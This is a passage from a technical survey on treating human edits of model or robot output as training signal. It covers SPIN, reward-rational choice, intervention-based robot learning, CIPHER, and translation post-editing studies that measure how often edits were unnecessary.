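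Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Training has nothing left to gain once the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's, though with a suitable setting it can still gain before then. Supervised fine-tuning has the same target. Losing in SPIN therefore doesn't, on average, reflect an answer's quality. But the cancellation requires many human answers to similar prompts, and a dataset often has just one for each prompt. That answer then always wins, and any alternative from the model always loses, even if it is equally good or better. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the human data limit what the model can achieve.

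The results fit this account. Over several rounds, the model's average score on a set of standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and later gains shrank towards zero. The winning answers came from dialogues that OpenAI's models had generated, so the experiments don't show what happens when a model approaches the quality of human writing.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, found that SPIN's average score peaked and then fell over successive training rounds. They attribute the fall to cases where the model's answer is identical to the dataset's. The reward gap is then zero whatever the model does, so the loss is constant and every possible model counts as optimal. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, give the same explanation. It is correct for identical answers, but two good answers to a prompt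 often differ. The loss then depends on the model, and training on the pair pushes the model away from one good answer and towards the other.

*SPACE* changes the loss to score the two answers separately, while *Triplets Better Than Pairs* adds a second ranking, which puts the current model's answers above those of the initial model. Neither method checks whether a particular model answer was good. *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (2024) comes closer to the PU reading. It also uses a model's own answers as losers, but it removes those that might be good. This raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants, more than using the answers without removing any.

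### What the original answer can still contribute

The main objection to learning only from $y'$, raised by Berger and colleagues, is that it discards information about what was wrong with $y$. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) provides some evidence that this information is useful. Ten students, most of them studying translation, corrected some sentences in English–German machine translations of talks and only marked the wrong words in others. A model trained on the markings did better when it was penalised for the wrong words than when it merely received no reward for them.

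The usual reply is that an edit doesn't identify the wrong words. In the same study, the students changed more than twice as many words when correcting as they marked when only marking errors. They left 26.20% of sentences unmarked but only 0.29% uncorrected. One student turned "Es war ein dicker Wald" ("It was a thick forest") into "Es handelte sich um einen dichten Wald". Replacing "dicker" with "dichten" was probably necessary, since "dicht" is the usual word for a dense forest. The new opening means the same as "Es war" and only makes the sentence longer. A method that ranks the edited sentence above the original penalises "Es war" along with "dicker".

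The markings are also an imperfect standard. Students couldn't mark missing words or bad word order, so some unmarked sentences may still have had faults. Students also agreed less about markings than about corrections, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.20 against 0.54. But when people edit 99.7% of sentences, the formula above gives almost the same share of acceptable answers among edited sentences as among all sentences, so an edit alone is almost no evidence that a sentence was unacceptable.

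Even the label on $y'$ is less certain than this view requires. PU learning normally assumes that every labelled positive is positive, but editors miss errors. In one of the talks, the machine translation changed the name of a program from "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the mistake remained after editing. Training on $y'$ alone would treat the wrong name as part of a good answer.

The reply is also weaker where people leave most drafts alone, as they may in a product where editing takes time. An edit is then considerable evidence against the draft, and supervised fine-tuning doesn't use that evidence. A PU method can use it by treating the edited draft as less likely to be acceptable than the average draft, without labeling it wrong. Working out how much less likely requires knowing how often people edit answers that were already acceptable.

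## The view that an edit's meaning depends on why the person made it

On a third view, the meaning of an edit depends on what else the person could have done and how much effort that would have taken. A user with thirty emails to answer probably won't stop to replace "Could you send the file by Friday?" with "Please send the file by Friday." unless the difference matters to them. An annotator whose job is to edit drafts may make the same change without much thought. A developer who always ranks the edited sentence above the original treats these two people alike, as does one who always ignores the original, so on this view neither rule can be right for everyone.

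### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put this idea into a general form. They wanted a single way for robots to interpret demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections, spoken instructions and even being switched off. In each case they treat what the person does as a choice from a set of options, $C$, and assume that people tend to choose options that lead to a higher reward:

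$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

Here $c$ is the chosen option, $\psi(c)$ is the behaviour it leads to, and $r$ is the reward of that behaviour. $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best option, from choosing at random when $\beta = 0$ to almost always choosing it when $\beta$ is large. The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer, from the choice alone, which rewards would have made that choice likely.

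For an edit, $\psi(c)$ is the text the person ends up with, which is $y$ if they leave the draft alone and $y'$ if they edit it. If these are the only two options and $\beta = 1$, the formula becomes $\sigma(r(x,y') - r(x,y))$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Jeon and colleagues call this reading "improvement", and it matches the view that an edit ranks the new answer above the old one. If the options include every text the person could have written, the edit becomes a demonstration, and the learner infers that $y'$ is about as good as any of them. This is a stronger claim than that $y'$ is another acceptable answer. Jeon and colleagues use "correction" only for when a person pushes a robot's arm during a movement. The options are then all the pushes the person could have given, and the learner works out how each would have changed the rest of the arm's path.

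The same two texts can therefore be evidence of different things. Suppose a writing tool has one button for a more direct version and one for a more formal version, but no way to keep the draft. A click on the first button shows that the user preferred the direct version to the formal one, but not whether either was better than the draft.

When people can give several kinds of feedback, the options they pass over can also be informative. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between kinds of feedback the meta-choice. They simulate it with a robot crossing a grid that contains lava, where a simulated person can either correct the robot's path or switch it off. When every available correction leads through lava, the person switches the robot off, and a robot that takes into account that corrections were possible can be more confident that lava is bad. In a chat product, a user may be able to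 edit an answer, request a new one or write their own. Someone who changes three words when they could have discarded the draft has shown that it was worth keeping. The edit can then be evidence in favour of the original answer, but a record that lists the original only as the loser omits this evidence.

### How effort changes the evidence

Jeon and colleagues mention in a footnote that people may also weigh their own effort. Suppose that making an edit costs an effort $e$, measured on the same scale as the reward. Leaving the draft alone is then worth $r(x,y)$ to the person, and editing it is worth $r(x,y') - e$. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives

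$$P(\text{edit}) = \sigma(\text{gap} - e), \qquad \text{gap} = r(x,y') - r(x,y)$$

Suppose a busy user has an effort of 2, while an annotator told to edit has an effort of −1 because returning a draft unchanged feels like not doing the job. Each person sees two drafts, one that they could improve by 0.5 and one that they could improve by 3.

| | Busy user ($e = 2$) | Annotator told to edit ($e = -1$) |
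|---|---|---|
| Chance of an edit if the gap is 0.5 | 18% | 82% |
| Chance of an edit if the gap is 3 | 73% | 98% |
| What an edit suggests | large gap, 4 to 1 | large gap, 1.2 to 1 |
| What an untouched draft suggests | small gap, 3 to 1 | small gap, 10 to 1 |

If the two gaps were equally likely beforehand, an edit by the busy user raises the probability of the large gap from 50% to 80%, while the same edit by the annotator raises it only to 55%. A developer who weights both edits equally will rely too little on the user's edit or too much on the annotator's.

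When someone whose job is to edit finds nothing to change, the draft was probably good, whereas a busy user may leave a mediocre draft alone because changing it isn't worth the trouble. An instruction to edit therefore makes edits less informative but untouched drafts more informative, so a developer who keeps only the edited drafts discards the better evidence.

The formula also puts the chance of a neutral edit, where the gap is 0, at 12% for the busy user and 73% for the annotator. If the pressure to edit grows further, the chance of an edit approaches 100% for every gap, so an edit provides no information about the draft.

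These odds depend only on the gap, so a developer can't use them to determine whether the original answer was acceptable. Knowing the effort helps the developer tell neutral edits from the rest, but the developer also needs a minimum standard to tell necessary edits from improving ones.

### Interventions and behaviour that is good enough

Some robotics researchers build such a standard into their methods. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) had an expert watch a learner drive and take over when necessary. They assume that the learner's situation and actions are good enough as long as the expert doesn't take over, and that a takeover means the situation, the action or both were not. These assumptions constrain the learner's estimate of how valuable each situation and action is. The learner only has to find out which ones are above the threshold for good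 enough, which is easier than finding the exact value of each. On a real and a simulated driving task, it learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples, or about one minute, of expert control.

The threshold plays the same role as the minimum quality $m$ in the definition of an acceptable answer. Applied to text, the method would treat an unedited draft as evidence that $q(y) \ge m$ and any edit as evidence that $q(y) < m$, so it would count every edit as necessary. That is reasonable when an expert takes the wheel to avoid a wall, but less so when someone rewords an email. The threshold is open to question even for driving. A reviewer for the conference where Spencer and colleagues presented the work liked the idea of "good enough" behaviour but noted that the bar for self-driving cars is fairly high.

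Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, replace the fixed threshold with a probability. They ask the reader to imagine a robot arm moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop. Most people would step in, but fewer would if the jar were plastic, because less is at stake. In their model, the chance that a person intervenes is

$$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi\big(Q_{\text{human}} - Q_{\text{robot}} - c\big)$$

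where $Q_{\text{human}}$ is the value of what the person would do, $Q_{\text{robot}}$ is the value of what they expect the robot to do, and $c$ depends on the effort of taking over. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. This is nearly the effort formula above. The main difference is that the supervisor has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the method must also learn what the person expects. Someone who edits a draft has already read it.

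Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised a robot arm as it put an octagonal block through a matching hole. The participants intervened around 30–40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than a rule that always predicted no intervention, and better than a neural network trained on the previous rounds. However, the researchers chose the effort $c$ themselves, with values between 3 and 150 depending on the task. In the simulations, they tuned it to keep interventions below 30%. A developer with a log of edits would also need a way to set the effort.

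*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked such assumptions against what people do. Eight people, all with experience of controlling robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned, which produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference model to estimate the value of any action. By its estimates, the robot's current action was about as good when people intervened as when they did not. People tended to intervene after the robot had stopped making progress for a while.

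The participants' actions were often no better than the robot's. Depending on the participant, the human action had the higher estimated value in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. In 30.1% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from its goal. On average, the corrections would have taken 3.16 times as long as the best action to reach the goal, compared with 1.91 times for complete human demonstrations.

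Some of this apparent error may be a difference in method. The fully trained robots preferred different actions from those the humans chose, although both had high success rates of about 70–80%. Teegavarapu and colleagues think people often corrected towards another valid strategy, such as grasping an object from the right when the robot would learn to grasp it from the left. Such a correction is close to a neutral edit. A reference model that has learned one strategy can also undervalue another, so the share of corrections that helped may be higher than measured.

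Teegavarapu and colleagues then built a model in which people are more likely to intervene when recent progress falls below a threshold. On held-out data, 17.5% of the interventions it predicted took place, and it predicted 60.6% of the interventions that took place. A model that used only the robot's current action scored 11.4% and 44.9%, and random guessing at the right overall rate scored 8.4% on both measures. The progress model ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with four human supervisors did. But most of the interventions it predicted never happened, so it is a poor guide to why someone intervened at a particular moment.

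If people edit text in a similar way, the history of a conversation matters. A user might leave the phrase "Could you send" in three drafts and replace it in the fourth because they have grown tired of it. The fourth draft is then no worse than the first, and the user's leaving the phrase in earlier drafts doesn't show that they liked it. The record $(x, y, y')$ could reveal the reason for the edit only if the context $x$ included those drafts. Korkmaz and Bıyık list the same limitation for their model, which uses only the current situation.

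### Corrections that change more than the person intended

A developer may know that a person had a good reason for an edit but not know which part of the edit that reason explains. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, describe someone who drags a robot's arm away from a laptop. This also moves the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. A learner can fit the correction perfectly by concluding that the person doesn't want the arm near the table's edge.

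The email edit has the same problem on a small scale. The user may have cared only about turning the question into a request, but the new sentence is also one word shorter, and a reward model may learn to score shorter emails higher.

Roboticists have tried at least two remedies, which Ngui and colleagues summarise. Bajcsy and colleagues showed in 2018 that a robot learned fewer unintended lessons if it updated its estimate only for the feature that a correction changed most. This works when the largest change is the one the person intended. Bobu and colleagues (2020) handled corrections about a feature the robot doesn't know by having it judge how well the features it does know explain the correction. If they explain it poorly, the robot could lower $\beta$ in Jeon and colleagues' formula, so that the correction changes its estimates less. For text, this would mean learning little from an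 edit that fits none of the reasons the developer has thought of.

Ngui and colleagues suggest having people edit the robot's surroundings instead of its movement. The robot repeats the same movement while the person rearranges the objects around it until the movement is acceptable. Since the robot's path, speed and posture stay the same, only the object that moved can explain the edit. Their system, FERRET, learns from a sequence of such changes, or from a sequence of robot positions that runs from bad to good. Both use a loss derived from the Bradley–Terry model.

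The experiments compared three versions of FERRET with an earlier method, FERL, using five random seeds for each amount of data. In the most relevant test, a cup stood next to the laptop and only the laptop mattered. When the training data consisted of robot movements, none of the models identified the laptop as the reason, and all learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood. When the data consisted of edits that moved the laptop, the version with hand-built descriptions of how the robot and each object were related learned something close to the true preference. The other two versions, which had to learn these relations, learned to avoid too wide an area around the laptop, and FERL didn't connect the preference with the laptop at all.

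In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. Ngui and colleagues added examples with a closed cup and trained the models to score every position in them equally. These ties gave the models evidence of when the preference doesn't apply. The two versions without hand-built relations came close to zero error for the closed cup.

Ngui and colleagues produced all the training examples themselves and have not yet run a user study. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn from well-chosen edits, but not whether ordinary people would make such edits. Editing the surroundings may also be easier for a table with two objects than for an email, where a person would have to say which recipient or deadline would make the draft acceptable.

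Ngui and colleagues also mention an edit that stops exactly where the behaviour becomes acceptable, which could show how much a preference matters relative to the effort of moving. They leave this for future work. Such an edit would also mark the minimum standard.

### Writing the reason down

A language model can also infer the reason for an edit and describe it in words. Gao and colleagues do this with a method called CIPHER, which implements their PRELUDE framework. For each new request, CIPHER looks up the most similar earlier requests and the preferences it inferred from the user's edits to its answers. A language model combines these preferences into one description, such as "bullet points, brief", and writes the answer with that description in its prompt. If the user then makes only a small edit or none, CIPHER keeps the description. If the edit is larger, CIPHER prompts the language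 model to infer the preference that best explains the change and stores the result for later.

Gao and colleagues tested this over 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 of writing emails, with GPT-4 simulating the user. The user's preference depended on the type of document, which CIPHER was not told. The best version of CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing.

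Its explanations were less accurate than these reductions in editing suggest. Gao and colleagues checked whether each inferred preference was closer in wording to the true preference than to those for the other document types. It was closer 48–57% of the time for summaries, where guessing would score 20%, and 36–49% of the time for emails, where guessing would score 25%. The version that reduced email editing the most was also the least accurate on emails, at 36%. An assistant can apparently produce drafts that need less editing without correctly inferring why the user edited the earlier ones.

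One of their examples shows how a wrong reason can persist. The simulated user wanted summaries of scientific abstracts written like tweets, in simple English with emojis. By round 20, CIPHER had picked up the emojis but had also inferred a preference for bullet points, which the user wanted for Wikipedia articles instead. The bullet points were still in its description at round 193.

Inferring the wrong reason for an edit can also be worse than inferring none. Another method in the same experiments inferred a single preference from the first few edits and applied it to every later document. On summaries, it led to about 35% more editing than the assistant that learned nothing, although the results varied a lot between runs.

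Every simulated edit had a reason by construction, so the experiments don't test what CIPHER infers from an unnecessary edit made out of habit. CIPHER also infers a reason only if an edit is large enough, so it might never infer one for a small but necessary repair, such as a corrected date.

A small study with people gives a little more evidence. Three people received a stated preference and were asked to edit 20 answers from CIPHER and from an assistant that knew the true preference, leaving alone any answer that already fitted. They left 60% of CIPHER's answers unedited and 76.7% of the other assistant's, so they edited almost a quarter of the answers even when the assistant knew the preference. The study doesn't show whether the assistant failed to follow the preference in those cases or the editors changed answers that were already fine.

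A user can read and change an explanation in words, which is one clear advantage over a score. A user who sees "prefers direct requests" can reply that this applies only to contractors.

### Feedback that stays open to reinterpretation

Any method that settles on one reason for an edit may settle on the wrong one. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Learning Normativity* (2020) that a learner shouldn't have to treat any piece of feedback as final. People make mistakes when they give feedback, and they can also be wrong about how a machine should interpret it, so there is no perfect standard to rely on. Demski therefore wants a learner to be able to use feedback that is only probably right, and to reinterpret earlier feedback as it comes to understand people better.

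In the effort example, a developer might not know whether the busy user or the annotator made an edit, and might consider both equally likely. The chance of an edit is then 50% for the small gap and about 86% for the large one, so the edit favours the large gap by about 1.7 to 1. That ratio should fall to 1.2 to 1 if the developer later learns that the annotator made the edit, or rise to 4 to 1 if it was the busy user.

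To make that revision, the developer needs the original record and any new information about who made the edit. CIPHER stores its inferred preference and a numerical summary of the request but not the edit itself, so a better method couldn't reinterpret the edit later. Ordinary reward-model training has a similar problem because a record's effect on the model's parameters is hard to reverse, although a developer who has kept the data can retrain from the start.

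A learner that can reinterpret any feedback could also wrongly treat a repair as a matter of taste. If the firm does forbid staff to phrase deadlines as questions, a system that infers the user just likes the word "please" will keep breaking the rule. Demski recognises this risk and wants a system that can reinterpret what people say but can't ignore them altogether. His proposal is a research agenda and doesn't include a tested method for learning from edits.

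### When the model of the person is wrong

Every method in this family depends on a model of the person, and a wrong model affects every edit it interprets. Suppose ten annotators independently receive the same draft with a gap of 0.5. They have instructions to edit, so each has an 82% chance of changing it, and eight do. A developer who knows about the instructions concludes from the eight edits and two untouched copies, by about 24 to 1, that the gap is small, while one who assumes the annotators were busy users concludes, by about 7,200 to 1, that it is large. More annotators would make the second developer even more confident.

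The opposite mistake, taking busy users for annotators, is just as damaging. If seven of ten busy users edit a draft with a gap of 3, the correct odds are about 590 to 1 in favour of the large gap. A developer who makes this mistake gets odds of about 290 to 1 in favour of the small gap. An error about why people edit doesn't average out with more data.

A developer can also be wrong about which options people had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies the ways a robot can misjudge the options behind a demonstration or correction. Different kinds of mistake lead to meaningfully different inferred rewards and performance, but some neither help nor harm on average. So a developer doesn't need a perfect list of everything a user could have written. It matters more whether the user could have left the draft alone, because if they had to change it, the edit isn't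 evidence that the draft was worse.

Jeon and colleagues tested a related mistake in their grid world, where the robot can learn from the person's choice of feedback type. They varied how carefully the simulated person made this choice and how carefully the robot assumed they had made it. If the person was at least moderately careful, misjudging exactly how careful did little harm. But a robot that assumed careful choice drew badly wrong conclusions and behaved worse when the person chose at random. Jeon and colleagues conclude that dropping the assumption of careful choice is safer for people who seem to choose poorly.

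Milli and Dragan had reached a similar conclusion in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019). They distinguish people who just act well from people who choose their actions to teach the robot. They proved that when the person and the robot share a goal, a robot is more robust to error if it assumes the person isn't teaching. Users who know that an assistant learns from their edits may start to fix things they would otherwise have ignored. By this result, a developer who is unsure should still read an edit as an ordinary attempt to get a usable text, not a lesson.

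These results favour modest assumptions, but a developer still needs some model of how people edit. A developer who ranks every edited answer above the original assumes that people edit only when they see an improvement. Even Misra and colleagues' equation, which balances edits in one direction against edits in the other, is a claim about how people behave.

A developer can't learn the right model from the edits alone, because only the difference between the gap and the effort enters the formula. The busy user with an effort of 2 edits a draft with a gap of 3 in 73% of cases, and the annotator with an effort of −1 edits a draft with no gap just as often. An edit rate of 73% could therefore come from reluctant editors working on poor drafts or eager editors working on fine ones. Collecting more edits under the same conditions doesn't distinguish these cases, so the developer needs separate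 information about the effort or the drafts.

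## How often people edit answers that were already acceptable

Someone who didn't edit the drafts can judge whether each original answer needed the editor's change. In several such checks by translation researchers, the share of edits judged unnecessary ranged from about a fifth to almost two thirds.

### Edits that the text did not need

In *Post-editing quality*, Koponen and Salmi (2017) studied five translation students who edited a machine translation from English into Finnish. The text was a BBC web page of 27 segments (roughly, sentences) explaining how readers can send in material. The students had instructions to use as much of the machine's wording as possible, to get the meaning and grammar right, and to restructure a sentence only if its meaning was wrong or unclear. For every edited word, Koponen and Salmi then judged whether the new version was correct and whether the sentence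 had needed the change to be comprehensible, grammatical or accurate.

| Did the sentence need the edit? | New version correct | New version wrong | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 377 | 20 | 397 |
| No | 235 | 36 | 271 |
| Only in part | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| All edits | 620 | 59 | 679 |

The 34% in the paper's abstract is the share of all 679 edits that were correct but unnecessary (235 edits). The paper also gives 38%, which is those 235 as a share of the 620 correct edits. The 235 excludes 36 unnecessary edits that introduced an error. Including them, 40% of all edits changed wording that was already acceptable.

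About 13% of the unnecessary edits introduced a mistake into correct text, while 5% of the necessary edits failed to fix the problem. The students also missed errors in about 3% of the words they left unchanged.

Some types of edit were much more likely to be unnecessary than others. Koponen and Salmi judged 80% of word-order changes and 70% of deletions unnecessary, but 84% of insertions, 70% of changes to a word's form and 67% of word substitutions necessary. Finnish grammar explains much of this. Finnish word order is relatively free, and verb endings already show who is acting, so a student can usually delete "we" or "you" without changing the meaning. The figures could be quite different in English, where deleting the subject often makes a sentence ungrammatical.

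### How the count depends on the machine

Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019), in *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections*, extended the count to 33 students, including the five from the earlier paper, so the two studies are not independent. They used the same text and instructions but separated the results for three kinds of translation system: a rule-based system, which works from dictionaries and grammar rules; a statistical system, which assembles phrases found in existing translations; and a neural network. Each student edited nine sentences from each system.

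| | Neural | Rule-based | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 1,667 | 1,972 | 1,499 |
| Necessary edits | 1,044 | 708 | 1,069 |
| Unnecessary edits | 623 (37%) | 1,264 (64%) | 430 (29%) |
| of which correct | 576 (35%) | 1,200 (61%) | 393 (26%) |

Students edited the rule-based output the most, although it needed the fewest edits. They also overlooked more errors in it (80, compared with 49 in the neural output and 56 in the statistical output), but counting those doesn't change which systems needed more editing. A developer who penalised each system by how much students edited it would therefore have given the largest penalty to the system with the fewest errors of meaning and grammar.

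Pronouns account for much of the difference between the rule-based and neural systems. The rule-based system translated all 31 subject pronouns in the English text, although Finnish can omit them, and 17 of the 18 possessives. The neural system kept only four subject pronouns and one possessive. Students deleted many of the extra pronouns, and Koponen and colleagues counted those deletions as unnecessary because the sentences were already correct.

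Unnecessary edits might be harmless if they averaged out, but students evidently removed pronouns much more readily than they added them. They made 456 correct but unnecessary deletions in the rule-based output, but only 93 correct but unnecessary insertions of any kind in the neural output, where almost all of the pronouns were missing. A reward model trained on these edits would learn a consistent preference for sentences without pronouns.

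The experiment itself partly caused another group of edits. English "you" can be translated into Finnish as singular or plural. The rule-based system always used the plural, the statistical system always used the singular, and the neural system varied. Because each student's text combined output from all three systems, it switched between the two forms. Some students made the forms consistent, more often by changing plurals to singulars than the reverse. Koponen and colleagues counted all of these edits as unnecessary. Students might have made fewer of them if each text had come from a single system.

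### How the count depends on the editor

Professionals also edit more than they need to, though inexperience might explain why students do. For her doctoral thesis, *Translating the post-editor*, de Almeida (2013) had 18 people edit machine translations about information technology, eight in French and ten in Brazilian Portuguese. All but one had worked as translators for at least three years, and half for more than eleven. She counted a change as essential if the sentence needed it to be grammatical and accurate, and as preferential if the sentence was already both.

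Preferential changes made up 25% of the items she recorded for French and 16% for Portuguese. Essential changes the editors failed to make accounted for 11% and 15%, and new errors for about 5% overall. The preferential shares are lower than the Finnish ones partly because her totals include changes nobody made. Of the essential and preferential changes the editors did make, 29% were preferential in French and 20% in Portuguese.

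The share of changes that were preferential varied widely between editors. One Portuguese editor made 152 essential changes and 9 preferential ones, so 6% were preferential. One French editor made 109 essential changes and 95 preferential ones, or 47%. Even among the Portuguese editors, who all worked on the same text, the share ranged from 6% to 28%. Editors with more post-editing experience tended to make fewer preferential changes, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily be chance with 18 people.

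The Portuguese editor with 9 preferential changes also missed 60 essential ones, more than anyone else. Koponen and Salmi's lightest editor, a student who changed 89 words compared with the heaviest editor's 169, had the highest share of correct and necessary edits but also accounted for more than half of the errors the group overlooked. The effort formula would predict this for reluctant editors. One exception is another of de Almeida's Portuguese editors, who made 58 preferential changes and still missed 53 essential ones.

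A developer can't correct for these differences with one average rate. If the developer assumes that a quarter of all edits are unnecessary, the estimate will be about four times the true rate for one of de Almeida's editors and about half the true rate for another.

### A check on whole answers

All of these studies count individual edits, but a reward model compares whole answers. A smaller check in *skLEP* (Šuppa, Ridzik and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing language models in Slovak, comes closer to what a developer needs. For part of the benchmark, the researchers machine-translated English test questions and had native speakers correct them, which changed fewer than 5% of the samples. To find out whether those changes were needed, they gave the original machine translations of 30 edited and 30 unedited samples to three other native speakers, each of whom had a doctorate or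 was working on one. These judges decided by majority vote whether each translation was accurate.

| | Judges found the translation inaccurate | Judges found it accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Edited samples | 14 | 16 |
| Untouched samples | 1 | 29 |

The judges thus confirmed that an edit was needed in 14 of the 30 edited samples. The paper's text gives 15, but its table shows that the fifteenth was the unedited sample, which didn't start with a capital letter.

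Although people left almost every translation alone, more than half of their edits were to translations that were already accurate. Edited translations were still far more likely to be inaccurate than untouched ones (47% against 3%). But inaccurate translations were so rare overall that an edit raised the chance of inaccuracy only to about even. With only 30 cases, the true share of unnecessary edits could plausibly be anywhere between about 36% and 70%.

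The judges also rated whether each edit improved the translation. They found that 28 of the 30 did, one made no real difference, and one made the translation worse by repeating a word. At least 14 of the 16 unnecessary edits were therefore improvements. These ratings may be too generous, since Šuppa and colleagues don't report hiding which version was edited, and people may assume that a revised text is better. But if the ratings are roughly right, a developer who treated the 16 unnecessary edits as ties would have discarded mostly real preferences.

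### Why 34% is a ceiling on neutral edits

Koponen and Salmi's 34% includes every correct edit to wording that was already acceptable, whether the edit improved the text or was neutral. The share of neutral edits could therefore be anywhere from zero to 34%. It can't be as high as 40%, because that figure also includes edits that made the text worse by introducing errors.

Comments by Koponen and colleagues suggest that many of the edits within this upper limit were improvements. They note that deleting redundant pronouns may improve the style, and that frequent pronouns can make Finnish sound stilted and overly literal. They also suggest that when nearly all the students made the same unnecessary change, the aim may have been to make the text more readable. In a clearer case of a neutral edit, one of the 33 students replaced *miten*, all three systems' translation of "how", with the synonym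 *kuinka*.

The true figure could be well below the ceiling. If seven in eight of the correct but unnecessary Finnish edits were improvements, as in the Slovak check, neutral edits would make up only about 4% of the total. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the Finnish students probably made more changes of little value than the Slovak speakers did. The students were given a text to edit, while the Slovak speakers chose a few samples to correct from many.

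Robin (2018), as described by Koponen and colleagues, divides a reviser's changes to a human translation into three kinds. Compulsory changes fix a breach of the language's rules or the client's brief, optional changes follow norms or help the reader, and "pointless" changes only reflect the reviser's taste. These correspond closely to necessary, improving and neutral edits. The Finnish studies separated only necessary edits from unnecessary ones, so someone would have to go through the unnecessary edits again to find out how many were pointless.

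### Who decides what was necessary

In both Finnish studies, the researchers themselves judged which edits were necessary. For the larger one, they first assessed three texts together and drew up a list of acceptable solutions. Two of them then assessed each of the other 30 texts, and they agreed on necessity for about 90% of the edited words, compared with roughly 50% expected by chance. This is good agreement, though a shared list makes it easier to agree. It shows that the researchers applied their standard consistently, but another group might have chosen a different one.

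The number of edits that count as unnecessary depends heavily on the editing standard. In Koponen and Salmi's text, the machine translated "output" into Finnish as the word for "production" in one sentence and the word for "publication" in another. If both words fitted the meaning, a student who made them match had made an unnecessary edit under the rules of light post-editing. Koponen and Salmi point out that consistency would matter more in a full post-edit, and a client who wanted to publish the page might well insist on it. O'Brien (2022) observes that organisations may differ on what counts as an "essential" fix.

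Raising the minimum standard $m$ reclassifies some unnecessary edits as necessary, which lowers the upper bound on the number of neutral edits. The number itself doesn't change as long as both versions still meet the standard, because whether two wordings are equally good doesn't depend on $m$. A count of neutral edits would therefore be more stable than a count of unnecessary ones.

Editors also aren't always sure which edits are necessary. Koponen and Salmi cite a study by Flanagan and Christensen (2014) of three trainee translators who worked with published guidelines for post-editing. The trainees understood the rules on grammar and meaning but interpreted those on style differently, and afterwards they reported spending a lot of time on unnecessary stylistic changes. Because the trainees themselves considered these edits unnecessary, that judgement doesn't depend only on a researcher's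 stricter reading of the task.

### From edited words to whole drafts

The share of edited words that didn't need changing can differ from the share of drafts that were acceptable. Suppose the user who turned "Could you send the file by Friday?" into "Please send the file by Friday." also had to change Friday to Thursday. Counting words and punctuation marks, that makes four edits. If the user rephrased the request only out of habit, three of the four, or 75%, were unnecessary. The draft was still unacceptable because it gave the wrong deadline, so it would be right to rank the edited version first.

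Koponen and Salmi's students made about five edits per segment. If each edit had a 40% chance of being unnecessary, independently of the others, all five would be unnecessary only about 1% of the time. But edits aren't independent. Some segments may have contained nothing worse than redundant pronouns, and changing one word can force changes to others, as when a new Finnish verb requires a different case ending on its noun. The share of segments that were acceptable without editing was therefore probably well above 1%, though it could have been far below 40%. Koponen's earlier study of eleven editors suggests a higher share for short, simple texts, since almost every translation that one person edited was accepted unchanged by someone else.

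The age of the systems matters too. The Finnish translations came from systems of around 2016, and one sentence from the neural system was still half in English ("The osa of of the uutise is very tärkeä"). Newer systems make fewer such errors, so their output should need fewer edits. If people keep making unnecessary edits at the same rate, those edits become a larger share of the total. In the neural output, students made about 27 necessary and 16 unnecessary edits per 100 words. Halving the necessary edits and leaving the others unchanged would raise the unnecessary share from 37% to about 54%. The Slovak result, from a better and more recent system, is close to that figure, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm the prediction.

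### Chat, prose and code

These counts all come from translation, not from chat assistants, writing tools or coding assistants. People editing the output of those tools have more room to make unnecessary changes because no source text limits the answer, but busy users also have less reason to make them. We can't tell from the translation figures which effect is stronger.

Product logs can make it easy to measure the share of answers that people leave unedited, but that share alone doesn't show how many of the edited answers were acceptable. Unedited answers aren't always acceptable either, since a programmer may accept a suggestion that contains a bug and find it a week later.

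A developer can sometimes run the original and edited versions of code through the same tests. If the original fails a required test and the edited version passes, the edit was necessary. If both pass, the edit may still have been necessary, for instance because the original had a security flaw that the tests didn't cover or broke one of the firm's coding rules. Prose rarely has such tests. A writer who removes a cliché from a model's short story has a reason for the edit, but someone still has to decide whether the story was good enough with the cliché, and a magazine editor and a parent looking for a bedtime story may reasonably disagree.

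## Whether the two answers alone show which kind of edit was made

The user's request and the two answers are sometimes enough to show which kind of edit was made. If the request mentions a Thursday deadline, the draft says Friday and the edited version says Thursday, the edit was clearly necessary. The change from "Could you send the file by Friday?" to "Please send the file by Friday." is harder to classify, because both sentences are good English and neither shows whether the firm has a rule about deadlines.

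### Two editors who leave the same record

Suppose a strict editor changes a draft only if it is unacceptable, while a fussy editor changes any draft they would have worded differently. The strict editor's firm forbids staff to phrase deadlines as questions, but the fussy editor's firm has no such rule. Both editors receive "Could you send" and return "Please send". The records are identical, although the draft was unacceptable only at the strict editor's firm.

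A larger log doesn't solve this problem. Suppose people edited 600 of 1,000 drafts and left 400 alone. At least two explanations fit, if fussy editors would have worded every draft differently:

| | All editors strict | Half strict, half fussy |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable drafts, all edited | 600 | 200 |
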